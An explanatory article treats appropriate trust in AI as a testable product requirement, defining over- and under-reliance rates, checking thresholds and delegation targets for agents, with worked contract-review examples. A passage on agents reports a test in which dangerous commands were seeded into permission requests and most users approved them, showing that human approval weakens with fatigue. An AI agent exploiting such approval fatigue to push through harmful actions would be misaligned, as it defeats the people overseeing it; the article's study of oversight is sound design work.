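# Appropriate trust as a system requirement for AI products

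## Trust, reliance and the idea of a reliance requirement

Appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, is trust that matches how much a system deserves it for the task at hand. The idea grew out of research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where people sometimes followed a machine that was failing and sometimes refused to use one that worked. AI products have the same problem. A system that reads medical images or flags suspicious payments is usually right but sometimes wrong, and its value depends partly on whether users can tell when it is wrong. Teams routinely set a target for the model's accuracy. They can also set a target for how users act on its answers, and delay release until the product meets both.

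Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour towards the system's output, such as accepting, checking, changing or rejecting it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a given scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. A translation tool may therefore be trustworthy for a restaurant menu but not for a contract.

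Over-trust is more trust than a system's trustworthiness warrants, and under-trust is less. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called the matching behaviours "misuse" (over-reliance on automation) and "disuse" (its neglect or underuse). Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

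### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that comes between beliefs and actions. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, that trust shapes their intention to use it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Other factors also have an influence at every step, including workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability.

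A driver who has used the same navigation app for years may trust it completely but not rely on it for a short trip across their home town, leaving it off because typing in the address takes more effort than the directions would save. A month later, the same driver is in a foreign city with a rental car whose built-in navigator has already sent them the wrong way twice. They no longer trust the navigator, but they rely on it anyway because they know none of the roads.

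The example is invented, but research supports the mechanisms. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who felt sure of themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See also cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, which can be sensible.

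For a product team, a trust survey is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the AI appropriately. A user can rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the review is weaker evidence about how radiologists or accountants behave. But a trust score doesn't show which outputs were wrong, whoever the participants are.

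### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a tool reads invoices and suggests whether to pay each one, and a clerk accepts or rejects the suggestion. Each suggestion is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The letters stand for counts.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance (*a*) | Under-reliance (*b*) |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance (*c*) | Appropriate rejection (*d*) |

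Three quantities follow from the table:

- The error rate, *e* = (*c* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), is the share of all outputs that are wrong.
- The over-reliance rate, *o* = *c* / (*c* + *d*), is the share of wrong outputs that users accept.
- The under-reliance rate, *u* = *b* / (*a* + *b*), is the share of right outputs that users reject.

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, so it falls when people catch a larger share of the model's mistakes. Reducing the number of mistakes does not by itself lower the rate.

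For example, out of 1,000 suggestions, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Clerks in one office accept 810 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so *u* is 10% and *o* is 40%. Clerks in a second office accept 765 of the right ones and 85 of the wrong ones, so *u* is 15% and *o* is 85%. Both offices accept 850 suggestions, so a dashboard that tracked only acceptance would show 85% for each, although the second office accepts more than twice as many wrong ones.

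This happens because the acceptance rate equals (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *e* × *o*, and when errors are rare the first term is much larger than the second. The second office is also a special case because its clerks accept right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their decisions carry no information about correctness. Anyone who accepts a fixed share *p* of outputs regardless of quality will have *o* = *p* and *u* = 1 − *p*, so the two rates add up to 1. In the first office they add up to 0.5, which means those clerks are telling good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, if not very well.

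The table simplifies a good deal. Lee and See concede that reliance is usually a matter of degree. A clerk who corrects one digit and approves the rest has neither accepted nor rejected the suggestion, so the team has to decide in advance how to count such cases. A clerk may also reject a wrong suggestion and then enter a different wrong answer. A clerk who accepts a right suggestion may have known the answer already. Finer measures of reliance handle that last problem by recording the user's own answer before the system's appears.

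The table is also hard to fill in, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Users at work generally don't know this, since they would have little need for the tool if they did. The counts therefore have to come from cases with a known answer or from errors discovered later.

### From an aim to a requirement

In engineering, a requirement is a statement that someone can check the finished product against. It needs a subject (who or what it covers), a condition (the circumstances in which it must hold), a threshold for passing, and a way to verify the result.

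The requirement "Users shall trust the product" does not specify which users, what they are doing, or what pressure they are under. It sets no level of trust and no method for measuring it. More seriously, a product could satisfy it by persuading people to accept its mistakes.

A testable version for the invoice tool might read as follows:

> Accounts clerks with at least two weeks' experience of the tool, working at their normal daily volume, shall accept no more than 15% of its wrong suggestions and reject no more than 5% of its right ones, in a test on 2,000 past invoices that includes 200 seeded errors.

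A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place among the outputs to see whether users catch it. The percentages here are placeholders, and a real team would set its own based on the harm each kind of mistake does. The statement must be one that an office can fail. The first office would fail it on both counts, with 40% against a limit of 15% and 10% against a limit of 5%, even though its acceptance figure looks healthy.

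The requirement needs limits on both *o* and *u*. A warning so alarming that clerks rejected every suggestion would reduce *o* to zero, and an interface that pre-approved every suggestion would reduce *u* to zero. Each product would pass a test of that measure alone, yet be useless or dangerous.

A reliance requirement should specify the working conditions as carefully as the numbers. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had several tasks to do besides monitoring a highly reliable system often missed its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same multitask result with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. A team that tests its invoice tool on rested volunteers with no other work may therefore measure less over-reliance than would occur in a real office.

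The requirement names the task for a similar reason. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the capability of each part of a system, and temporally specific when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Trust can match a system's average performance without being specific in either sense. If the invoice tool is excellent on printed invoices and poor on handwritten ones, clerks who trust it moderately on everything will check too many printed invoices and too few handwritten ones. Separate limits for each kind would expose this problem, which a single pair of rates for all invoices could hide.

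### What the requirement does not ask for

A reliance requirement complements the separate aim of making the system trustworthy, but meeting one does not guarantee the other. Better accuracy lowers *e*, but it also gives people less reason to stay alert, so *o* can rise. Lee and See distinguish "trustworthy" automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, whose workings and limits people understand well enough to rely on it appropriately. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice because its users know when to doubt it, though they offer this as a question for research rather than a rule. A reliance requirement also cannot make up for an inaccurate model. If half the suggestions are wrong, the tool is of little use even to clerks who catch every error.

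Increasing adoption is a different aim from making trust appropriate. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) observe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that earlier research had mostly tried to maximise reliance on advice, trust in it or acceptance of it. Product teams have a commercial motive to do the same. But more acceptance is an improvement only when the additional outputs people accept are right. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", which means deliberately reducing trust in a product that people already over-trust. Irlenbusch (2026) finds in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, that people may underuse beneficial AI and may also over-rely on deficient systems. A general rule to increase or reduce trust would therefore be wrong for some products.

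### Can anyone require trust of a system?

A natural objection to making trust a requirement is that trust is a user's state of mind, so a requirement that depends on it is not a requirement on the product. An engineer can specify how fast a page loads, but not what a user believes about it.

The objection succeeds against "users shall trust the product" but not against the testable version. A limit on over-reliance works like a usability requirement. For example, a team may require that nine in ten first-time customers complete a payment within three minutes. Whether they manage it depends on their eyesight, patience and experience as well as on the design. The requirement describes a result that the product and a specified group of people must produce together, and nobody reads it as an order to the customers. When they don't produce that result, the team changes the product.

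The reply holds only if design has a real influence on reliance, and there is good reason to think it does. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so an operator who ignores the alarm is responding to the designers' choice. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" to mean automating functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and they hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

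The objection is still partly right. Lee and See report that general readiness to trust varies between people and between cultures, and that gossip among colleagues affects reliance on a system. A vendor controls little of this. If an employer doubles its clerks' workload, the over-reliance rate may rise with no change to the software. Naming the users and conditions limits what the vendor is responsible for, but it also means that a pass in one office is weak evidence about another. Usability is also an easier case because a faster checkout is nearly always better, whereas the right response to an AI output depends on whether that output is correct.

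### Reliance first, trust second

Researchers have not settled the terms. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between it and appropriate reliance. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour distinct. Irlenbusch combines two of these, describing trust in AI as a calibrated form of reliance. Some scholars would make reliance the basic concept. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that in medicine, building the public's relationship with AI on trust is at best ineffective.

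The most developed case is Ferrario's (2025) *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026, volume 36, article 5), which starts from a long philosophical dispute. Many philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra, such as a belief in the other party's goodwill. Since an AI system has no goodwill, some conclude that people can rely on it but never trust it. Ferrario drops the extra condition and treats reliance as the relation between person and system, and trust as a quantity that describes that relation, as speed describes a movement. Trust is higher when the person puts fewer resources into monitoring the system or is more confident that it will succeed. On this account, any reliance involves some degree of trust.

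Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But before deciding, Bob rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but much less efficient, and on Ferrario's account, trusting the system less means relying on it less efficiently. Ferrario adds a third test, calibration, which requires that people rely on the system because of what it can do and not through luck.

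This account does not obviously cover the driver who trusts the navigation app but leaves it switched off, a case that Lee and See's definition covers easily. Ferrario accepts that many scholars will continue to model trust in AI on trust between people, and that nobody has yet systematically tested the quantitative framework.

Both accounts lead a team writing requirements to set its limits on reliance, where it can count outcomes, so the team does not have to choose between them. Trust as an attitude remains useful for diagnosis. If clerks accept too many wrong suggestions because they believe the tool is nearly perfect, clearer information about its errors may help. That information probably won't help if they doubt the tool but have no time to check, and the remedy is then to reduce their workload or make checks quicker.

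Bob's case also shows that the two rates leave out the time and effort users spend. He and his colleagues would have identical values of *o* and *u*, so a test that recorded only those would rate the system equally successful for all of them. A requirement can add a third limit, on the time or effort that users may spend to meet the limits on *o* and *u*.

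## Setting target levels of reliance

The limits for the invoice clerks were placeholders. Defensible limits depend on how much harm a mistake does and how much effort it takes to check for one. Users lose the time the tool was supposed to save if they check everything, and they leave its mistakes for someone else to find if they check nothing.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an output is right with probability *p*. Accepting a wrong output costs *L* on average, and a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of errors. A user who accepts without checking expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. A user who checks pays *c* every time and still expects to lose (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* to the errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when

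*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*,

which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

The right-hand side is the checking threshold. It rises with the stakes and the quality of the check, and it falls as checks become more expensive. If *c* exceeds *dL*, the threshold is negative and no output is unreliable enough to be worth checking.

An invented example shows how much the stakes matter. A company uses an AI assistant to review contracts from several hundred suppliers. The assistant labels each clause "acceptable" or "needs changing" under the company's policy, and a lawyer accepts or rejects each label. The assistant is wrong on 4% of clauses. Checking a clause against the policy costs about $20 in lawyer's time and catches 90% of wrong labels. Accepting a wrong label costs $2,000 on average for a liability clause, which settles who pays when something goes wrong, but only $50 for an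 administrative clause, such as the address for notices.

For liability clauses, *c*/(*dL*) is 20/1,800, so the threshold is about 98.9%. The assistant is right only 96% of the time, so the lawyer should check every liability label. Checking reduces the expected cost per label from $80 to $28 ($20 for the check and $8 for the errors it misses). For administrative clauses, *c*/(*dL*) is 20/45 and the threshold is about 56%, so the lawyer should accept those labels unread. Checking them would raise the expected cost per label from $2 to $20.20.

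The formula assumes that fixing a caught error is free and that checking never leads the lawyer to reject a correct label. If fixing an error costs *r*, then *L* − *r* replaces *L*.

People seem to weigh these costs, at least roughly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the researchers raised the payment for a correct answer, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Mazes are very different from contracts, but the result is evidence against the idea that over-reliance is simply a fixed weakness of human attention.

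Real checks also vary in length. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that a defect remains undetected shrinks exponentially with time. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective.

Above that error rate, a worker who knows the true rate and checks optimally misses defects in 0.85% of drafts, however good the model is. A better model only makes the work faster, until it is good enough that checking can stop. The over-reliance rate *o* therefore rises as the model improves, even for this worker. It is 10% when the model errs on 8.5% of drafts and 50% when it errs on 1.7%. The constant 0.85% depends on the exponential search curve. With other curves, Lijo found that the share of drafts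 with missed defects varies with the model's error rate.

The same model gives a reason to prefer caution. A worker who believes the AI errs one-tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes after the extra defects are dealt with. A worker who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the prompt understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

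A team also needs evidence to stop checking. By Lijo's rule, it needs about 3/*q* consecutive audits with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. For liability clauses, *q* is 1.1%, so the lawyers would have to check about 270 labels and find no mistakes.

### From tolerable errors to a limit on over-reliance

A lawyer can use the checking threshold to decide whether to check a single clause. A requirement has to cover thousands of clauses, so the team can start from the number of undetected errors it is prepared to tolerate. If a share *e* of the assistant's outputs are wrong and users accept a share *o* of those, undetected errors make up a share *e* × *o* of all outputs.

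Suppose the company will tolerate undetected errors in 0.4% of liability clauses. If a contract has ten such clauses and errors are independent, about one contract in 25 will contain at least one undetected error. Since *e* is 4%, *o* may not exceed 0.4/4, or 10%. The company could sensibly base the 0.4% on the lawyers' own rate of undetected errors when they work without the assistant. Lijo recommends comparing finished work done with and without a tool, using auditors who don't know which is which.

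In this example, 10% is also the lowest *o* that the lawyers can reach, because even a careful check misses one wrong label in ten. If they skip the check on one wrong label in ten, *o* rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and undetected errors nearly double to 0.76%. The company should know this before it commits to the target. It could look for a better check, or decide that 0.4% is too strict.

The limit on under-reliance needs its own reasoning. At *u* = 5%, lawyers reviewing 1,000 liability labels would reject 48 of the 960 right ones. If they also met the limit on *o*, they would reject 36 of the 40 wrong ones. More than half of their rejections would then be mistaken, even though they met both limits. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a needless rejection leads to. If it leads to a ten-minute talk with a colleague, 5% may be fine, but if it leads to reopening negotiations with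 a supplier, the limit should be lower.

The full requirement covers people with at least two weeks' experience of the assistant, working at their normal volume and spending no more than ten minutes on a typical liability clause. Its limits differ by task, stakes and user group:

| Users | Liability clauses ($2,000 per accepted error) | Administrative clauses ($50 per accepted error) |
|---|---|---|
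| **Contract lawyers** | Accept no more than 10% of wrong labels and reject no more than 5% of right ones | Reject no more than 5% of right labels; no limit on *o*, provided that *e* stays at or below 4% |
| **Purchasing staff without legal training** | Send every clause to a lawyer | Same limits as for lawyers |

The administrative column has no limit on *o* because the lawyers are supposed to accept those labels unread, which makes *o* close to 100%. The limit must therefore apply to the model's error rate. Purchasing staff may not decide on liability clauses because, in this example, they would catch only half of the wrong labels. Even if they checked everything, 2% of clauses would have an undetected labeling error, five times the tolerable rate.

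### What a confidence score adds

So far every label has had the same 96% chance of being right. Many systems can attach a score to each output, and users can then save their checks for the doubtful ones. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) proved that if the score is calibrated, meaning that outputs scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, the best policy for deciding when to run a thorough check has two cut-offs. The system accepts outputs above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest for the thorough check.

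Confidence scores need to be sharp as well as calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues define sharpness as how often the score comes close to 0 or 1. An assistant that is right about 96% of clauses and reports 96% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which clauses to read.

Suppose the contract assistant gives 80% of liability labels a score of 99.5% and the other 20% a score of 82%. The average is still 96%. Under the 98.9% threshold, the lawyers should check only the low-scoring fifth. The expected cost drops from $28 a clause to $19.20, but undetected errors rise to 0.76%, so the product fails its requirement.

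The conflict arises because the threshold minimises expected cost, while the 0.4% limit caps the error rate regardless of cost. If *L* included every consequence of a mistake, the company would have no reason to pay the extra $8.80 a clause. A team that keeps the cap should be able to name the harm that *L* leaves out, such as a regulator's loss of confidence or a small chance of a ruinous claim, and should relax the cap if it can't.

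In the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues built, the operator instead sets limits on wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, which correspond closely to *o* and *u*. The algorithm then adjusts the cut-offs to meet those limits with few thorough checks. It also sends a small random share of high-scoring answers for checking, because it can adjust its cut-offs only from checked answers and would otherwise have no data on the ones it accepts. The tests used mathematics problems and puzzles, where a thorough check gives a definite answer, whereas a lawyer's check does not.

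### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A team that misses its target needs to know whether users follow the system too often overall, or about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses caused by these two problems.

Their framework looks only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since agreement reveals nothing about whom the person followed. The reliance level is the share of these disagreements in which the final decision goes the AI's way. Four scores then matter:

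- The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real users did.
- Behavioural performance is what the real users scored.

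Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, measured as the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, measured as the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and actual performance. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the rational benchmark, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

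Suppose a lawyer and a contract assistant disagree on 100 liability clauses, and each correct decision scores one point. Sixty clauses have standard wording, and the assistant is right on 90% of them. Forty have unusual wording, and it is right on 40% of those. Always following the assistant scores 70, the baseline. Following the assistant on the standard clauses and the lawyer on the unusual ones scores 78, the benchmark. The ideal reliance level is therefore 60%, the share of clauses on which the assistant should be followed.

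The lawyers actually follow the assistant 70 times, on 55 standard clauses and 15 unusual ones, and score 71 on average. The best possible score with 70 acceptances is 76. They lose two points by relying on the assistant slightly too often and five by relying on it in the wrong places. Flagging unusual wording would address the five-point loss, while telling them to be more sceptical in general would address the two-point loss.

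Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalyzed data from two earlier studies. In the first, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suggested that explanations didn't improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the second, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could gain almost nothing by consulting them. A team in that position should ask whether it needs a human decision at all before it sets a target level of reliance.

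In a third reanalysis, of Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrest, reliance loss was lower but discrimination loss was slightly higher when participants recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's. A remedy that reduces one loss may therefore increase the other.

The framework also shows why the over-reliance rate is a crude measure. A user can follow a sensible policy and still accept some wrong outputs, because nobody can know in advance which 99%-likely answers will be wrong. A limit on *o* applies to outcomes, whereas Guo and colleagues judge the user's policy against what the user could have known. For a release decision, the outcome measure is simpler to test and harder to dispute. The framework's two losses are more useful when a product fails and the team must decide what to fix.

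They are also harder to measure. The team needs each user's own answer as well as the final one, and few workplaces record the user's own answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 could provide both because participants decided in steps. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues relied mainly on an upper estimate that comes close to giving the ideal decision-maker hindsight, which can make discrimination loss look too large. A more conservative estimate led them to the same conclusions.

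### Targets for agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a file store. Its user has more to judge than a single answer, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which to audit afterwards.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists task features relevant to this choice, including criticality, verifiability and reversibility. Criticality corresponds to *L*, and verifiability to *c* and *d*. Reversibility affects when to check. If the company can easily undo a mistake that it finds within a day, an audit the next morning is nearly as good as prior approval and doesn't hold up the work. If it can't undo the mistake, only a check before the action helps.

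*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take on its own. The agent must ask at the edge of the envelope, and outside it must pass the matter to a person or do nothing. The standard for acting alone gets stricter as the possible harm grows. The paper's examples include letting an agent draft a message but not send it, and place a hold on a fare but not buy the ticket.

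If the contract assistant became an agent that also edited and sent documents, its targets might look like this:

| Action | Control | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Add comments to an internal draft | Acts alone; lawyers audit one draft in 20 | No more than 4% of comments wrong |
| Send a marked-up contract to the supplier | A lawyer approves first | Lawyers approve no more than 10% of documents with a serious error and reject no more than 5% of sound ones |
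| Agree to liability terms | Not delegated | The agent stops and asks every time |

Only the middle row resembles the earlier requirement. In the top row, no person decides on each action, so the limit applies to the agent's error rate. The bottom row is a requirement on the software, which engineers can enforce by not giving the agent permission to sign. A full set of targets would also limit the rate at which the agent stops to ask about harmless actions. This rate is the agent's counterpart of *u*.

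Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as people get used to giving it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask permission before it runs commands. During each session, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, an over-reliance rate of about 86%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

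These figures show that *d* depends on how many checks a person has already done, which means the checking threshold does too. Suppose an agent's actions are right 99.5% of the time, a mistake costs $2,000, and a glance at a request costs $1. If *d* is 17%, the threshold is 99.7% and approval is worth its cost. If *d* drops to 5%, the threshold falls to 99.0% and approval costs more than it saves. Adding a permission request therefore makes the existing ones less effective, and the best target may be a small number of approvals that people take seriously.

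Asking users to approve a whole plan is one way to reach a target level of reliance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this design, in which the user can review and edit all the intended steps before anything happens. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. The high rejection rate suggests that people are reading the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch the bad ones, since they may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

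The experiment was also limited because testers worked on tasks set up for the study rather than their own code, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a product change. The published results don't include a corresponding figure for safe commands that the automated check blocked, so they cover only half of what is needed to set a reliance requirement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

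Teams should be able to lower delegation targets as well as raise them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, has the team keep a register of delegated work, with a level of autonomy for each item and a record of error rates and false acceptances. Those records determine when an item moves up or down a level. Because pressure to be productive tends to increase delegation, *HAIF* requires that people can take work back without friction or stigma.

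### Costs that nobody has measured

All this arithmetic depends on *e*, *L*, *c* and *d*, and most organisations know none of them well. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts and legal profession. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which New York's guidance draws on, says that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. It allows a lawyer to check less when earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". To judge this, the lawyer needs evidence of how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to detect, but Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools failed at particular times.

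A team can often decide without an exact figure for *L* by finding the value at which the decision changes. With the contract assistant at 96%, checking is worthwhile if an accepted error costs more than *c*/(*d*(1 − *p*)), which is about $556. The lawyers may not know whether a bad liability clause costs $1,500 or $5,000, but they can probably agree that it costs more than $556. Lijo proposes a similar break-even figure for a whole tool. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

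The catch rate *d* deserves more suspicion than the other quantities, because teams tend to assume that review works. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how to estimate it from records of the same clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. For one clinician with 38 cases, the paper's model implies that checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The example illustrates the method and is not a finding about doctors. If the lawyers' *d* were 9% instead of 90%, the threshold for liability clauses would fall from 98.9% to 88.9%. Their checks would no longer be worth making, and the company would need a better kind of check or a better assistant.

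For some errors, *d* is inherently close to zero. Williams points out that a reader can compare a false citation with the record, but nothing in a document shows what is missing from it. If the contract has no cap on liability, there is no label for the lawyer to reject. The lawyer would have to read the entire contract to notice the omission, which is the work the assistant was meant to replace. The company could add a list of required clauses and set a separate limit for missing ones.

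### Harm to other people

The company will naturally calculate *L* from its own losses. Suppose an administrative clause determines which subcontractors may handle customers' personal data, and a wrong label might cost the company $50 and its customers $5,000. If the company counts only its own loss, the threshold is 56% and nobody should check the label. Including the customers' losses raises the threshold to about 99.6%, which means everybody should check it.

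*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this problem will grow because the cost of producing work with AI is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. Firms can then profit from deploying unverified systems while other people bear the risk. The paper proposes liability rules that shift the cost of that risk back to the firm. Its argument is theoretical and some of its forecasts are sweeping, but the calculation in the data clause does not depend on those forecasts. Until the law makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, a team has to include that harm in *L* deliberately, or its target will be too lax.

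### Outputs with no single right answer

The rates *e*, *o* and *u* all depend on someone deciding what counts as an error. That is harder for a redrafted clause than for a label, which is either right or wrong. A clause may be clumsy, too generous or merely different from what another lawyer would have written. Lijo counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back, which is practical but depends on who the owner is. If two senior lawyers disagree about one redraft in ten, a limit of 0.4% on undetected errors is more precise than their judgement of what an error is. The team should measure that disagreement before it sets the limit.

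Huang and colleagues show that their model keeps its structure when a quality score replaces right and wrong. Guo and colleagues say their framework doesn't yet cover answers on a continuous scale, because people often settle on an answer between their own and the AI's.

Another approach is to make the output easier to judge. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work come with the condition that would have reversed it. The contract assistant might state that it accepted a liability cap because the cap exceeds the contract's value, and that it would have flagged a cap below that value. A reviewer can test that statement even if lawyers would word the clause differently. The supporting episodes come mostly from Lumbroso's own projects and have no comparison group, so it is still unclear whether such conditions help reviewers catch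 errors.

### Who may set the target

The person doing the checking usually has less at stake than the organisation. If a missed error costs the company $2,000 but costs the lawyer the equivalent of $200 in embarrassment and rework, the lawyer's threshold is 88.9%. The assistant is right 96% of the time, which is above that threshold, so a rational lawyer with accurate beliefs will accept its liability labels without checking them.

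Huang and colleagues build their model around this gap. In the model, small differences in a worker's ability to verify can produce an abrupt switch from checking to not checking, and a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at catching its errors, because they delegate more to it. Rewarding visible checking narrows the gap in the model, though by different amounts for different workers. A company that lets its users set the target should therefore expect too little checking, even from good users.

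The vendor is also badly placed to set the limits, since it gains from adoption and doesn't know how much a mistake harms each customer. It can supply *e* for each type of task, and evidence about *d*. The organisation that uses the product knows most about *L* and *c*, so it is best placed to set the limits, provided it has the means. Williams found that New York's guidance is for legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, which gives the job to people with little time or money for it.

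Outside rules set some targets, so a team can't calculate them itself. Where a New York judge adopts the state's 2026 model rule, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, even if checking is a greater burden than the error would be. The court has in effect set the tolerable rate of undetected fabricated citations at zero, and a legal team can weigh the burden of checking against the harm from errors only for other kinds of mistakes.

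## Design and launch choices that change reliance

When a product misses its limits on *o* or *u*, the team has to change something, but several obvious changes can make matters worse. Microsoft publishes a step-by-step guide, the *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* by Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025). A team first assesses how likely over-reliance is and how much harm it would do. It then works towards three design goals: give users a realistic picture of the system, signal when to verify an output, and make verification easier. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from obstacles they had seen in several user studies.

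The framework covers generative AI whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results. So it suits a contract assistant that works from a written policy better than a chatbot that consults no source.

### Assessing the risk

Microsoft groups the risk factors under the AI's mistakes, the impact of over-reliance and the characteristics of users. For mistakes, the team asks what kinds occur, how often, and how hard they are to spot. Mistakes include omissions and accurate answers to questions the user didn't ask. Rare mistakes may be harder to detect. The team gathers evidence from systematic measurement, user feedback and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail).

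An impact assessment then covers what happens when users accept those mistakes, for each use case and level of stakes. Microsoft suggests imagining the resulting news headline, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data" for a product that leaves information out of business documents.

Users are more likely to rely too much on an AI product when they know little about AI, have little expertise in the subject, are unfamiliar with the task or generally have high trust in AI. Teams assess these characteristics with surveys and existing research.

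A company that has set limits for its contract assistant has already done much of this work. The framework provides no thresholds. Its risk assessment covers only over-reliance, although Microsoft's stated aim includes helping people accept correct outputs, so a team with a limit on *u* has to ask separately who might reject correct outputs and why.

### A realistic picture of the system

In the talk *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu reported that most people, even advanced users, think of generative AI as a kind of web search. Someone who thinks this may assume the system found a sentence that it actually composed. Microsoft's suggested remedies include introductions at first use, tooltips, disclaimers and messages shown while the user waits.

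Microsoft recommends usability tests to check whether the interface makes clear that AI is present, what its role is, and what it can and can't do. User research and expert inspection of the interface then establish whether people find and understand the explanation of how the system works, including that a summary may be incomplete.

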